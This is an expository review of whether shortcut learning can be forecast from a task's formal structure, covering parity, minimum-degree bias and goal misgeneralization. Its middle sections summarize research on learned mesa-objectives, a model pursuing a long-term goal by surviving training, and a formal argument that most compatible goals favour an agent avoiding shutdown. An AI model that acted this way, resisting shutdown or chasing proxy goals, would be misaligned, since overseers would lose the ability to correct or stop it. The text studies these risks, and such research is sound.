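# Forecasting shortcut learning from the formal structure of a task before any training

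## What a forecast made before training has to say

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning system picks up a rule that works on its training examples but is not the rule its designers intended. Researchers mostly find such rules when a finished system fails on a new kind of input. Forecasting a shortcut means working out from a description of the task, before any training, that the system will go wrong and how.

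Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner, and moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When shape and position were no longer linked, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to use location rather than shape. At least three rules would have scored well on the original pictures, one based on shape, one on location, and one on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars.

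The *intended rule* is the rule the designers want the system to learn, here "go by shape". A *shortcut* is a learned rule that succeeds on the training cases but departs from the intended rule on others. The *proxy* is the feature or goal that the shortcut tracks instead of the intended one, here location. A *distinguishing case* is an input or environment on which the intended rule and the shortcut lead to different behaviour, such as a star in the top left corner. The *task specification* consists of the inputs, the correct outputs or rewards, and the training distribution, described without reference to any learner.

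*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field has no single formal definition of a shortcut: some researchers go by accuracy on data like the training data, others by whether a feature's link to the answer is causal, and others by how easily small perturbations break it. A definition in terms of behaviour suits forecasting, because a claim about what a system will do on a given input can turn out false. However, under this definition, what counts as a shortcut depends on what the designers intended. If they had wanted a detector of corners, shape would have been the proxy. The specification therefore has to include the correct answers on inputs outside the training set, because a shortcut is defined by its departure from those answers.

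### How training arrives at a rule

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations that use many adjustable numbers, called weights. Gradient training runs the network on a batch of training cases, measures the error, works out which direction to move each weight to reduce that error, and moves each weight slightly that way. It repeats this thousands of times or more. The optimiser determines the size and direction of the changes. The intended rule affects training only through the answers on the training cases, so any other rule that gives the same answers there fits equally well.

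In reinforcement learning, a system acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward instead of correct answers to copy. Its *policy* maps what it observes to the probabilities of its possible actions, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more probable. Policies can be shortcuts too. In the game CoinRun, for example, an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the end may head for the end instead of the coin. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) states the distinction between intended and shortcut policies for robots that follow instructions. The intended policy uses the instruction and the relevant parts of the scene, while the shortcut policy replaces the instruction with an irrelevant visual cue that accompanied it in training. Pairing one instruction with the cue that accompanied another creates cases that distinguish the two policies.

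*Parallel Recursive LSTM* (2026) describes classical recurrent networks as reading a sequence one item at a time and updating a hidden state of fixed size. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, uses attention to compare all the items with one another in parallel, over a fixed number of layers. It carries no running state from one item to the next. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) points out that its depth therefore limits how well it can track something that changes step by step.

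### Parity, and three strings that do not settle it

Parity is the task of saying whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd or even. The string 01101 has three ones, so its parity is odd. One rule solves every case, which is to read the string from left to right while remembering a single bit and flipping it at each 1. Parity is a good running example because nobody disputes the intended rule and because changing any one bit of the input changes the answer, so no part of the input is safe to ignore.

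Suppose the training set consists of 100 (odd), 011 (even) and 000 (even). On the eight strings of length three, parity and two rival rules give these answers:

| String | Parity | "Odd if the first bit is 1" | "Odd if there is exactly one 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (training) | odd | odd | odd |
| 011 (training) | even | even | even |
| 000 (training) | even | even | even |
| 001 | odd | even | odd |
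| 010 | odd | even | odd |
| 101 | even | odd | even |
| 110 | even | odd | even |
| 111 | odd | odd | even |

All three rules fit the training set perfectly. This is *unidentifiability*, which means the training cases are not enough to distinguish the intended rule from some other rule. The first-bit rule is wrong on four of the five unseen strings, but the exactly-one rule is wrong only on 111, so a short test could easily miss its error.

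Many more than two rules fit the observed cases. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that with $n$ possible inputs, $k$ possible outputs and $m$ observed cases, exactly $k^{n-m}$ rules fit, and on any unseen input each possible output comes from an equal share of them. Here, $2^{8-3} = 32$ rules fit, of which 16 classify 111 as odd and 16 as even. A learner with no preference among these rules would be right on unseen strings half the time, so forecasting which rule a system will learn requires an assumption about the learner.

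Assuming that a model learns the simplest rule that fits helps less than it seems to. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that when simplicity means shortness of description, it depends on the language of the description, and any preference can count as a preference for simplicity in a suitable language.

A forecast has to name the network's architecture as well as the task. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained several kinds of network to compute parity on strings of up to 40 bits and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. The best recurrent network scored 100 per cent, while the best transformer scored 52, where guessing gives 50. Both had the same task and training distribution, so the forecast "a network trained on parity will learn a shortcut" was right about the transformer but wrong about the recurrent network.

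In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a language model to compute the parity of 30-bit strings containing 10 to 20 ones. The model was perfect within that range and no better than chance outside it. They infer that it counts the ones in parallel and reads the answer off the count, which doesn't work for counts it never saw in training. On strings with far more ones or far more zeros than it had trained on, it tended to give one constant answer, so its accuracy jumped between zero and nearly 100 per cent from one count to the next.

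A forecaster cannot rely on a proof that transformers in general are unable to compute parity, because some can. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that single-layer transformers cannot compute it, but also constructs a four-layer transformer that does so under fairly realistic conditions. The obstacle seems to lie in training. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) shows that the weight settings that compute parity are isolated, meaning that on long inputs a tiny change to the weights usually yields a very different function. A forecaster therefore needs to know what gradient training tends to find as well as what the architecture can express.

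### Whether, which and where

"Will this system learn a shortcut?" runs together three questions, and a forecast can succeed on one while failing on the others.

Part of the forecast is whether a shortcut will appear at all. Unidentifiability makes a shortcut possible but not certain. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that a single training pipeline can produce many systems that score equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in use. Where that happens, the forecast should give the probability of a shortcut.

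A forecaster must also name the shortcut that the network will learn. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) reports on networks trained on data designed so that several cues had equal predictivity (how reliably a feature indicates the correct answer in training). The networks still favoured some cues, which points to differences in availability (how easily a given learner can extract and use a feature). On photographs of faces, they tended to favour ethnicity, then gender and age. None of these cues fully accounted for the networks' accuracy, which suggests that the networks were also using something the experimenters had not listed. A forecaster who ranks candidate shortcuts could likewise omit one that the network will use.

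A forecast must also cover which inputs the system will fail on and what it will do there. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) describes small vision models trained to name one of four shapes while texture usually matched shape. When the two conflicted, a convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters all over an image) was right 5.6 per cent of the time and a transformer-like model 3.8 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The models named the shape usually paired with the texture in 88 and 94 per cent of these cases, respectively. Someone who knows the proxy can predict the particular wrong answer, which is much more informative than a warning that accuracy will drop.

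### Four levels of information

Forecasters also differ in what they get to look at. There are four levels:

1. The specification alone.
2. The specification plus the architecture and optimiser.
3. Measurements on the model before it trains on the task.
4. Results from other, similar training runs.

Only a level 1 forecast is strictly a forecast from task structure. It may assume something about learners, such as that they favour simple rules, as long as the assumption is the same for every task and network.

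Level 1 can give hard limits on accuracy. Ootani (2026), in *Small Enough to Know Everything*, trained transformers on modular addition tables with a hundred cells and withheld whole rows. Given a declared class of candidate rules, one can calculate the best accuracy that any predictor could reach on the test cells. This ceiling is 100 per cent with no row withheld, and 71, 43 and 14 per cent with one, two and three rows withheld. Across 144 runs, with models of 12,000 to 50 million parameters, none significantly exceeded its ceiling. However, the ceiling does not identify which wrong rule a network will learn.

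The specification sometimes also shows where shortcuts can occur. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, trained networks to read handwritten digits when the only feedback was the result of an arithmetic rule applied to them. If the rule is multiplication and one digit is zero, the network can misread the other and still get the product right. In all 94 observed cases where misread digits gave a right answer, the product was zero. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 took the role of zero, every such error moved to cases involving 7. But one version of the same analysis flagged twelve other places where an ambiguity was possible, and no shortcut appeared at any of them.

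Facts about the learner can reverse a forecast, as with parity. Geirhos and colleagues say that a convolutional network's design would have kept it from using the location shortcut with the stars and moons. Training settings also belong at level 2, because Anil and colleagues found that models with the same architecture and data, and nearly the same training loss, could perform very differently on inputs of new lengths, depending on choices such as the learning rate.

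At level 3, for example, *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) measures how easily a simple linear readout can recover a relation between facts from a language model's internal activity before fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on new material). In one model, that measurement correlated at about 0.92 with how well new knowledge based on the relation generalized after fine-tuning. At level 4, *TuneAhead* (2026) uses a predictor fitted to the records of past fine-tuning runs.

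Extra information can improve a forecast. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained language models to show more of one trait, such as cooperation, and measured how far other traits shifted. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, forecast the shifts from descriptions of the experiment, and its forecasts had a rank correlation of about 0.35 with the observed shifts. Forecasts based on instructing the original model to show the trait, before training, reached 0.58, and those based on training other models reached 0.71. These were personality-like traits rather than shortcuts, and a language model's reading of a description is far from a formal analysis of a task, so the figures illustrate the levels of information but don't measure how good structural forecasts are. Measurements on the model are also not always reliable.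 Showing the model a few examples of the trait forecast the shifts well in one base model (0.67) but poorly in its instruction-tuned version (0.16).

Signals from the training run itself can be useful, but they fall outside all four levels because the forecast must be made before training begins.

### Judging a forecast

A forecast should be recorded before the result is known. Almost any failure looks predictable once the proxy has been found, because the task description nearly always contains some feature that seems to explain it. Ootani fixed the predictions and the criteria for success before collecting data across model sizes, then reported which predictions failed. One failed prediction was that an intermediate penalty on large weights would work best, which was not true at any size. The two relationships that held both involved quantities computed from the task.

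A forecast should also be tested on tasks that weren't used to build it. A measure of difficulty tuned on parity and modular addition may capture only what those two tasks have in common. Ootani plans to publish cryptographic fingerprints of predictions for five new families of task before running the tasks, which would meet both requirements.

A forecast should also beat a simple baseline. Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, used signals from a training run to predict whether a shortcut's damage would show within the next 200 steps. Accuracy was 74 per cent on a test where guessing gives 50, and a predictor based only on elapsed training time could not tell the cases apart. On a different architecture, accuracy dropped to 58 per cent. Xu's baseline was harder for the forecast to beat, because random misreadings drawn from each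 network's own error rates also clustered at zero. The arithmetic of the rule therefore explains the location of the errors without any appeal to training. But the baseline predicted only 6.2 such errors per run, and the networks made 9.4.

Experimenters usually pick tasks because they expect a shortcut there, so always predicting that the model will learn one scores very well on those tasks. A forecast from task structure has to beat this baseline, either by identifying the tasks on which the model will learn the intended rule, or by naming the proxy and the answers it will produce on particular cases where the proxy and the intended rule differ.

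## Arguments that some task properties favour proxies

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) used reasoning alone to make several forecasts about shortcuts in one kind of learned system, the *mesa-optimizer*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Gradient training is an optimizer because it searches for good weights. If the network it produces also works by searching, for example by comparing routes through a maze, that network is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it searches with is its mesa-objective. Most image classifiers are not mesa-optimizers, because they don't search for anything.

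Programmers specify the reward but not the mesa-objective, which is the objective the trained agent pursues. Training keeps whatever objective led to good behaviour on the training cases, and that objective may differ from the reward elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a maze in which every door is red during training. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward there, and an agent could pursue either one when it later meets blue doors and red objects that are not doors. "Reach something red" is then a proxy for the reward rather than for the designers' intention. Hubinger and colleagues treat a badly chosen reward as a separate problem, and in the examples below the reward and the intention agree.

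### Proxies in a causal graph

Hubinger and colleagues work out what can serve as a proxy by picturing the task as a graph, where each node is an attribute of the task and arrows run from causes to effects. Suppose a cleaning robot is rewarded for a clean floor but ends up maximizing the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. The robot does well in training because sweeping makes the floor clean. They call this side-effect alignment, because the clean floor is a side effect of what the robot pursues. If the robot can later scatter the dust back onto the floor, it will do so to sweep again.

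In instrumental alignment, a robot does what earns reward as a means to its mesa-objective, rather than as a side effect of pursuing it. For example, a robot that maximizes the dust in its vacuum cleaner has to clean the floor as long as the floor is the easiest source of dust. Once it comes across a potted plant, the soil is a better source. More generally, both kinds of alignment involve some attribute X that raises the mesa-objective and the reward. In side-effect alignment, X is the mesa-objective itself, and in instrumental alignment, X is what earns the reward.

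The graph gives a forecaster a list of candidate proxies: causes of the reward, effects of it, and attributes that share a cause with it. It also suggests a case that would distinguish each candidate from the reward, such as an environment where the connection breaks or where there is an easier way to achieve the proxy. But the graph doesn't rank the candidates. For example, sweeps and dust in the bag are both one arrow away from a clean floor. The list also leaves out any attribute that the forecaster didn't think to draw.

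The later *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) also uses a causal graph, which shows the causes and consequences of a pattern of computation gaining influence over an AI system's behaviour. It has the same limitation, because several motivations fit the graph perfectly. The system could pursue reward itself, pursue a long-term goal that it can reach only by surviving training, or have a patchwork of narrow habits that each earn reward in their own setting. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* emphasizes that all of these produce the same behaviour in training but could produce very different behaviour afterwards. Choosing between them requires assumptions about the learner. A bias towards motivations that take few parameters to represent favours the first two, which are more general, while a bias towards fast computation favours the patchwork.

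### Four arguments from the task

Hubinger and colleagues also give four reasons why training might favour a proxy over the real objective.

One such property is unidentifiability. Many objectives may fit the training environment but only one is right, so most mesa-optimizers that score well will have a wrong one. A more complex task can worsen this problem by adding attributes that rise and fall with the reward, or reduce it by making such attributes vary independently. To conclude that training will probably find a wrong objective, we must also assume that training doesn't strongly favour the right one. We also can't tell from this argument which wrong objective to expect.

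Training adds a further ambiguity because it selects systems by their behaviour. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, that nothing else turns the lamp on, and that the reward depends only on the lamp. A system that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamplight will both press the button as often as they can. The reward comes with the light and not with the press, so the training data show which one is rewarded. But this information doesn't help training select between the two systems, because they behave identically.

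The two systems in the lamp example would behave identically even without a delay, so the example does not show that delay leads to proxies. The ten-second delay provides extra evidence, but the training method does not use it. A different method might. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training a model directly to predict the reward, although training would still not determine its predictions outside the training cases. Adding episodes in which the button does not work and a second switch controls the lamp could also help, because they would separate the two objectives.

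Delay between an action and its effect on the objective matters more for the argument Hubinger and colleagues call proxy choice as pre-computation. A mesa-optimizer that pursues the true objective has to work out, whenever it acts, how the things it can observe affect that objective. Training can save this work by building in a proxy that reliably leads to reward. In their example from evolution, people care about food and pain, which are easy to act on. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

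"Risks from Learned Optimization" concludes that complex environments may push systems towards proxies, because proxies save more computation there and there are more of them to choose from. Its example of a stubbed toe, where avoiding pain takes less computation than working out how the injury affects reproduction, suggests the same for tasks with long delays, since a distant payoff usually takes more inference to foresee. The argument applies only if spending longer on computation before acting reduces reward, and if the proxy's link to the reward is stable throughout training. It describes the proxy only roughly, as something that should be easy to observe and dependable in the training cases. It also implies that penalizing slow computation might stop some mesa-optimizers from forming, but would make those that did form more likely to pursue proxies.

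*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that one kind of complexity, a wide variety of training environments, should have the opposite effect. It should favour more general motivations, because narrow habits do badly in settings that training has not yet covered. These motivations need not be the intended ones, since pursuing reward for its own sake is also general.

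According to the compression argument, a learner that favours short descriptions will tend to pick a wrong objective, because many wrong objectives fit the training data and some of them are probably simpler than the right one. Hubinger and colleagues expect the right objective to need an especially long description when the inputs carry little information about it. For example, evolution selected early humans for passing on their DNA, but although they could see food and feel pain, nothing they perceived revealed that DNA existed.

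The more complex an objective is, the more simpler alternatives it has. There are $2^k - 1$ bit strings shorter than $k$ bits, which is about a thousand for an objective that takes 10 bits to describe and about a million for one that takes 20. Most of these alternatives would fail in training, but Hubinger and colleagues infer that ruling out all of them gets exponentially harder as the objective gets more complex. Delay matters here only if it makes the objective longer to describe. The argument depends on training favouring short descriptions, in a language that matches the network's biases. Intuition is a poor guide to what is short in that language. Parity, for example, takes one sentence to state, but transformers struggle to learn it.

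Their remaining argument, subprocess interdependence, is about the order in which parts of a network develop. Gradient training improves each part given the current state of the others, so a part that is useful only in combination with others tends to develop after them. To pursue a proxy, a system needs a model of how its actions affect the proxy. To pursue the real objective, it also needs a model of how the proxy affects the objective. It should therefore pursue proxies first and perhaps the real objective later. If each link between action and reward requires its own part, a longer chain of links should prolong the proxy stage.

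This holds only if the network's computation divides neatly into such components, a condition that Hubinger and colleagues state themselves. The argument narrows the search for a proxy to things the system can affect without modelling the whole chain. It also predicts that the proxy comes first, which an experiment could refute. It doesn't predict whether the system will still be pursuing the proxy when training stops.

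### Drawing a goal at random

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, express unidentifiability mathematically. They represent a goal as a list of rewards, one for each state of the environment. A goal belongs to the *training-compatible goal set* if, in every state the agent visited in training, the trained agent's action is the best one according to that goal. In the CoinRun example, the set includes goals that reward reaching the coin and goals that reward reaching the end of the level. They assume that training picks a goal from this set at random, with every goal equally likely.

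They use this to forecast what an agent will do in a new state where it can either shut down or carry on. Suppose that no training state is reachable from there, that no reward is negative, and that the agent gives enough weight to future reward. The agent can collect the reward for shutting down only once, but it can return to some other states repeatedly. So if shutting down is best under a compatible goal, swapping the shutdown reward with the reward for one of those other states produces a goal under which carrying on is best. The new goal is still compatible with training, because the agent never visited either state there. If the agent can revisit $n$ states in this way, every goal that favours shutdown has $n$ counterparts that favour avoiding it, so at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals favour avoiding it. With nine such states, the share is at least 90 per cent.

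This forecasts a particular action without naming any goal, but the training task has almost no effect on the figure. $n$ is the number of states that the agent can reach in the new situation, and it depends on how heavily the agent weighs future reward. A simple training task and a very complex one would give the same answer. The forecast comes from the random draw, which is one of the assumptions Krakovna and Kramar want others to relax.

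Treating training as a random draw from the functions that fit the training data gives wrong predictions where they can be checked. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) considers a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition problems. $19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000-992}$ functions fit those 992 cases, and the fraction that would get more than half of the test problems right is too small for standard software to compute. A random draw would almost certainly produce a network that was useless on new problems, yet real networks generalize. Networks can represent the bad functions too, since researchers have deliberately trained some that fit their training data almost perfectly and do no better than chance on other data.

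Belrose and Pope were arguing against the claim that AI systems will probably scheme against people, but their objection applies to any forecast that treats all functions or goals that fit the training data as equally likely. A commenter on their essay added that moving the coin in a couple of per cent of CoinRun training episodes had fixed the problem there, even though astronomically many strange rules would still have fitted the data.

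A "random goal" is also ambiguous until someone specifies how training selects it. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/3 if one picks two random endpoints, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks a random midpoint inside the circle.

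Some defenders of counting arguments replied to Belrose and Pope that one should count settings of the network's weights instead of functions. A simple function leaves more of the weights free to take any value, so more settings compute it. Counting settings therefore favours simple functions and no longer implies that networks should fail to generalize.

### Room in parameter space and the order of learning

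The LessWrong post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (StefanHex and Julian_R, 2022) had already applied this idea to goals. In a network with only three weights, a goal that fixes one weight leaves a surface of suitable settings, while a goal that fixes two leaves only a line. If each weight ranges from 0 to 1 and a fixed weight has to fall within a window of width $\varepsilon$, the simpler goal occupies a volume of about $\varepsilon$ and the other about $\varepsilon^2$. With a window of 0.01, the simpler goal's volume is a hundred times larger. StefanHex and Julian_R suspect that training is correspondingly more likely to find it. On this view, complexity favours a proxy when the intended goal fixes more weights than the proxy does, and delay has no separate effect.

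Unlike the random draw, this argument ranks the candidate goals by simplicity, and the system should learn the simplest one that succeeds in training. In CoinRun, "go to the end of the level" is simpler than "pick up the coin and go to the end", so the agents should learn the first goal, which agrees with what they did. But StefanHex and Julian_R already knew what the agents had done, and the agreement depends on which goals are compared. In a footnote they mention "always travel to the right", which also works in training and could easily be simpler than either. The argument provides no way to tell which of these goals takes up more room in a real network. They presented the idea as a guess and proposed tests, such as perturbing and retraining a few hundred networks, but had no time to run them.

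A reader replied that it might be better to think about "kinetics rather than energetics", since the order in which a network learns things seems important. Volume would determine which rule a network learns if training moved freely among all the weight settings that work. But gradient training starts from one set of random weights and changes them little once the error is small. The network may therefore learn a rule that training reaches quickly, even if more weight settings implement another rule. The reader asked what determines the relative strength of the gradients towards different rules at the start of training. Theorists have proved results on this problem for simplified networks. Subprocess interdependence is an argument of this type. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* also says that its model won't be very helpful if what a system learns early on strongly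 affects what it learns later.

The volume argument has a more rigorous descendant. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, analyse an idealized learner that spreads probability over all possible weights and updates it with experience. The regret $G$ of a policy is how far its average reward falls short of the best possible. After $n$ episodes, the learner favours policies with a low value of

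$$F = nG + \lambda \log n,$$

leaving out smaller terms. Here $\lambda$ measures the complexity of the policy by the shape of the region around its weights, and it is lower when more nearby settings work almost as well. Early on, a simple policy can beat a more complex one that earns more reward. The preference switches at a number of episodes $n^*$ given by

$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G},$$

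where $\delta\lambda$ is the difference in complexity and $\delta G$ the difference in regret. If the complexities differ by 100 and the regrets by 0.1, the switch comes after about 9,100 episodes. If the regrets differ by only 0.01, it takes about 117,000. If no training case distinguishes the policies, the difference in regret is zero and the switch never comes.

A policy that follows a proxy loses reward only in cases where the proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour, so the rarer those cases are, the longer a simple proxy should last. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves something similar for training that maximizes average reward, which is vulnerable to proxies when such cases are rare enough. It also proves that training to minimize worst-case regret is robust, so a forecast depends on the training objective as well as on how often these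 cases occur.

Elliott and colleagues looked for the predicted switches in agents that searched a grid for cheese. The cheese was in the top left corner in 40 per cent of training episodes and in a random place in the others. The agents first moved up or left with equal probability, then headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. Their estimated complexity in these three stages averaged 28, 126 and 329 over 25 runs. Elliott and colleagues had chosen the settings that most often produced both switches, and the exact relation between their idealized learner and gradient training is still unknown. A bigger obstacle for a forecaster is that the formula for when a simple policy should give way to a complex one needs the policies' complexities, $\lambda$, which a task description doesn't supply and which Elliott and colleagues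 estimated from networks they had already trained.

### From candidates to a forecast

An informal argument can show that a proxy is possible by describing a goal that earns the same reward in training as the intended one. It can also identify cases that would expose the proxy and suggest which changes to a task should make proxies more likely. But it can't establish how likely a network is to learn a given proxy without a premise about the learner, and that premise needs its own evidence.

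In the maze with red doors, for instance, both "door" and "something red" fit, and it isn't obvious which is simpler for a network. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained convolutional agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, then had them choose between two objects in new mazes. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, which Brown and Young attribute to the biases of convolutional networks. Someone who knew this would expect such an agent to go for doors, but couldn't have predicted it from the task description alone.

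Brown and Young also trained agents on one object and then on another. The preferences the agents learned in the first stage often persisted after the second. But a model that ignored the order of the stages predicted the agents' preferences almost as well as one that included it. This is only weak evidence against the learning-order reply, which concerns what a network learns first within a single run.

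The assumption that an agent learns a definite goal also needs checking. Brown and Young found their agents fairly consistent. They gave each object a single score for each agent, and in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. But *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, by Dorn, Alex and Krueger, reports that agents in another simple environment generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and that the researchers often could not explain why an agent pursued one goal rather than another.

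## Theorems on which of two features is learned

Theorists have proved which of two features training will favour in a few simplified kinds of network. These proofs give forecasters the premise about the learner that informal arguments lack. Most of the results compare an intended feature with a simpler one that agrees with it on most or all of the training cases. Much of this work uses rules on bits, where complexity has an exact definition.

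### Writing a rule as a sum of products

Suppose each bit takes the value +1 or −1 instead of 0 or 1. The parity of two bits is then their product $x_1x_2$, which is −1 when exactly one of them is −1. There is exactly one way to write any function of $d$ such bits as a sum of products:

$$f(x) = \sum_{S} c_S \prod_{i \in S} x_i.$$

Here $S$ runs over all subsets of the bits, and the product for the empty subset is 1. The coefficient $c_S$ is the average of $f(x)\prod_{i \in S} x_i$ over all inputs. The degree of $f$ is the number of bits in the largest product whose coefficient isn't zero. A rule that copies one bit has degree 1, and the parity of $d$ bits has degree $d$. A majority vote among three bits is $\frac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - x_1x_2x_3)$, so its degree is 3.

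Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, break ties with a finer ordering. They add up the squared coefficients at each degree and compare two functions from the highest degree down. For example, if $x_1$ is always 1 in training, $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$ and $x_2 + x_3x_4$ agree on the training data and both have degree 2, but the second has only one degree-2 term, so it ranks lower. For any training set, exactly one function that fits it ranks lowest, and they call it the minimum-degree interpolator.

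### The lowest-degree rule that fits

Suppose the intended rule is $x_1x_2$, but $x_1$ is always 1 in training.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Intended rule $x_1x_2$ | Proxy $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (training) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The intended rule $x_1x_2$ and the proxy $x_2$ both fit the training cases. A learner biased toward low-degree rules will learn $x_2$, which is wrong on every input with $x_1 = -1$. This forecast identifies the proxy, the inputs on which it fails, and the answer it gives there. It needs only the task specification and one general assumption about learners, so it belongs to level 1. But it depends on how the inputs are presented. If preprocessing supplied $x_1x_2$ as an extra input, the intended rule would also have degree 1.

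A network's output is a number, so training can also produce a blend, $(1-\alpha)x_2 + \alpha x_1x_2$. When $x_1 = -1$, this equals $(1-2\alpha)x_2$, which has the wrong sign if $\alpha < 1/2$. Abbe and colleagues call $\alpha$ the leakage and use it to measure how far a network departs from the minimum-degree forecast.

The forecast has been proved for the random-features model, a network with one hidden layer in which training changes only the output weights and the other weights keep their random initial values. Gradient descent that starts with the output weights at zero finds the output weights with the smallest sum of squares that fit the data. A product of $k$ bits correlates only weakly with the random hidden units, so building it requires a sum of squares of at least the order of $d^k$, where $d$ is the number of input bits. With 100 input bits, $x_1x_2$ therefore requires a sum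 of squares roughly 100 times as large as $x_2$ does.

The theorem assumes that the rule depends on a fixed number of bits, that training covers every input outside the withheld set, and that the number of hidden units and then the number of input bits grow without limit. The result also depends on the activation function, the operation each hidden unit applies to its weighted sum of inputs. If the units square that sum, one-bit and two-bit products are about equally easy to fit, and the preference between them disappears. With ReLU units, which change negative sums to zero and leave positive ones unchanged, the preference remains but is weaker.

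Abbe and colleagues prove related results for two kinds of linear network that start from small weights. Linear networks can represent only a constant plus a weighted sum of single bits, so these theorems cover only whether the network uses an input that never changed in training, not whether it learns the product $x_1x_2$.

### Where the forecast holds without a proof

The evidence for transformers is experimental. Abbe and colleagues trained encoder-only transformers, in which every position can attend to every other, on three functions of 15-bit inputs. One was the parity of two bits with the combination (−1, −1) withheld. The lowest-degree polynomial that fits the other three combinations is $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, which gives −3 on the withheld combination instead of 1. In all three cases, the transformers learned a function very close to the lowest-degree one. Ordinary networks with four hidden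 layers deviated from it noticeably more, and high learning rates could increase the deviation.

Irrelevant inputs can also affect which rule is learned, although they don't change the degree of either rule. When the task was the parity of four bits with one of them stuck at 1, a transformer that received only those four bits almost recovered the intended rule. When a few irrelevant bits were added, it learned the three-bit proxy instead. Someone who first tested the task without the irrelevant bits could wrongly conclude that there was no risk of shortcut learning.

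The position of the bits mattered in transformers with causal attention, where each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones. The inputs had 16 bits, and these models received no separate position information. When the task was the product of the first two bits, the leakage was 0.55 if the first bit was stuck at 1 but −0.02 if the second was. At 0.55 the output on the unseen inputs has the right sign, though only just. Adding position information reduced the leakage from 0.55 to 0.17.

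Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, reversed the forecast by changing the architecture. An ordinary transformer trained on two-bit parity scored 100 per cent on the seen inputs and 0 on the unseen ones in all five runs. Adding a learnable attention mask that initially favoured interaction between the two relevant positions raised accuracy on the unseen inputs to 100 per cent. Setting the initial attention weights to produce the same pattern left it at 0, because the pattern disappeared during training. Designing the mask required knowing which bits the intended rule used.

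*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) comes closer to a theorem for transformers. It bounds the error by an expression that grows with the number of products in the rule and the cube of the rule's degree. But it assumes an idealized learner that finds weights no larger, and no more sensitive to small changes, than those in a transformer constructed by hand. The bound also covers only new cases from the training distribution, so it doesn't show which of two rules will be learned if they agree there. For a rule made of ten two-bit products on 20-bit strings, the bound becomes informative at 8,192 examples if one term is measured by experiment. Without that measurement, it needs about two billion examples, roughly 1,900 times the number of distinct 20-bit strings.

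Sensitivity is another candidate, besides degree, for measuring which functions are simple for transformers. It is the number of single bits whose flipping would change the answer. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that on long enough inputs, a randomly initialized transformer almost never computes a function for which every input has at least one such bit. It therefore predicts that transformers will be effectively unable to learn to report the first bit of a string, even though that rule has degree 1 and so is among the simplest by degree. On short inputs the two measures may not conflict, but a forecaster who relied on degree for long strings could predict that the network will learn a proxy that it can't.

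### Inputs with more than two values

Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024) extend the analysis to non-binary inputs in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*. They prove that the random-features model still finds a function of the lowest possible degree if its random hidden weights are vanishingly small, or if the inputs are complex numbers evenly spaced around a circle (+1 and −1 are the two-valued case).

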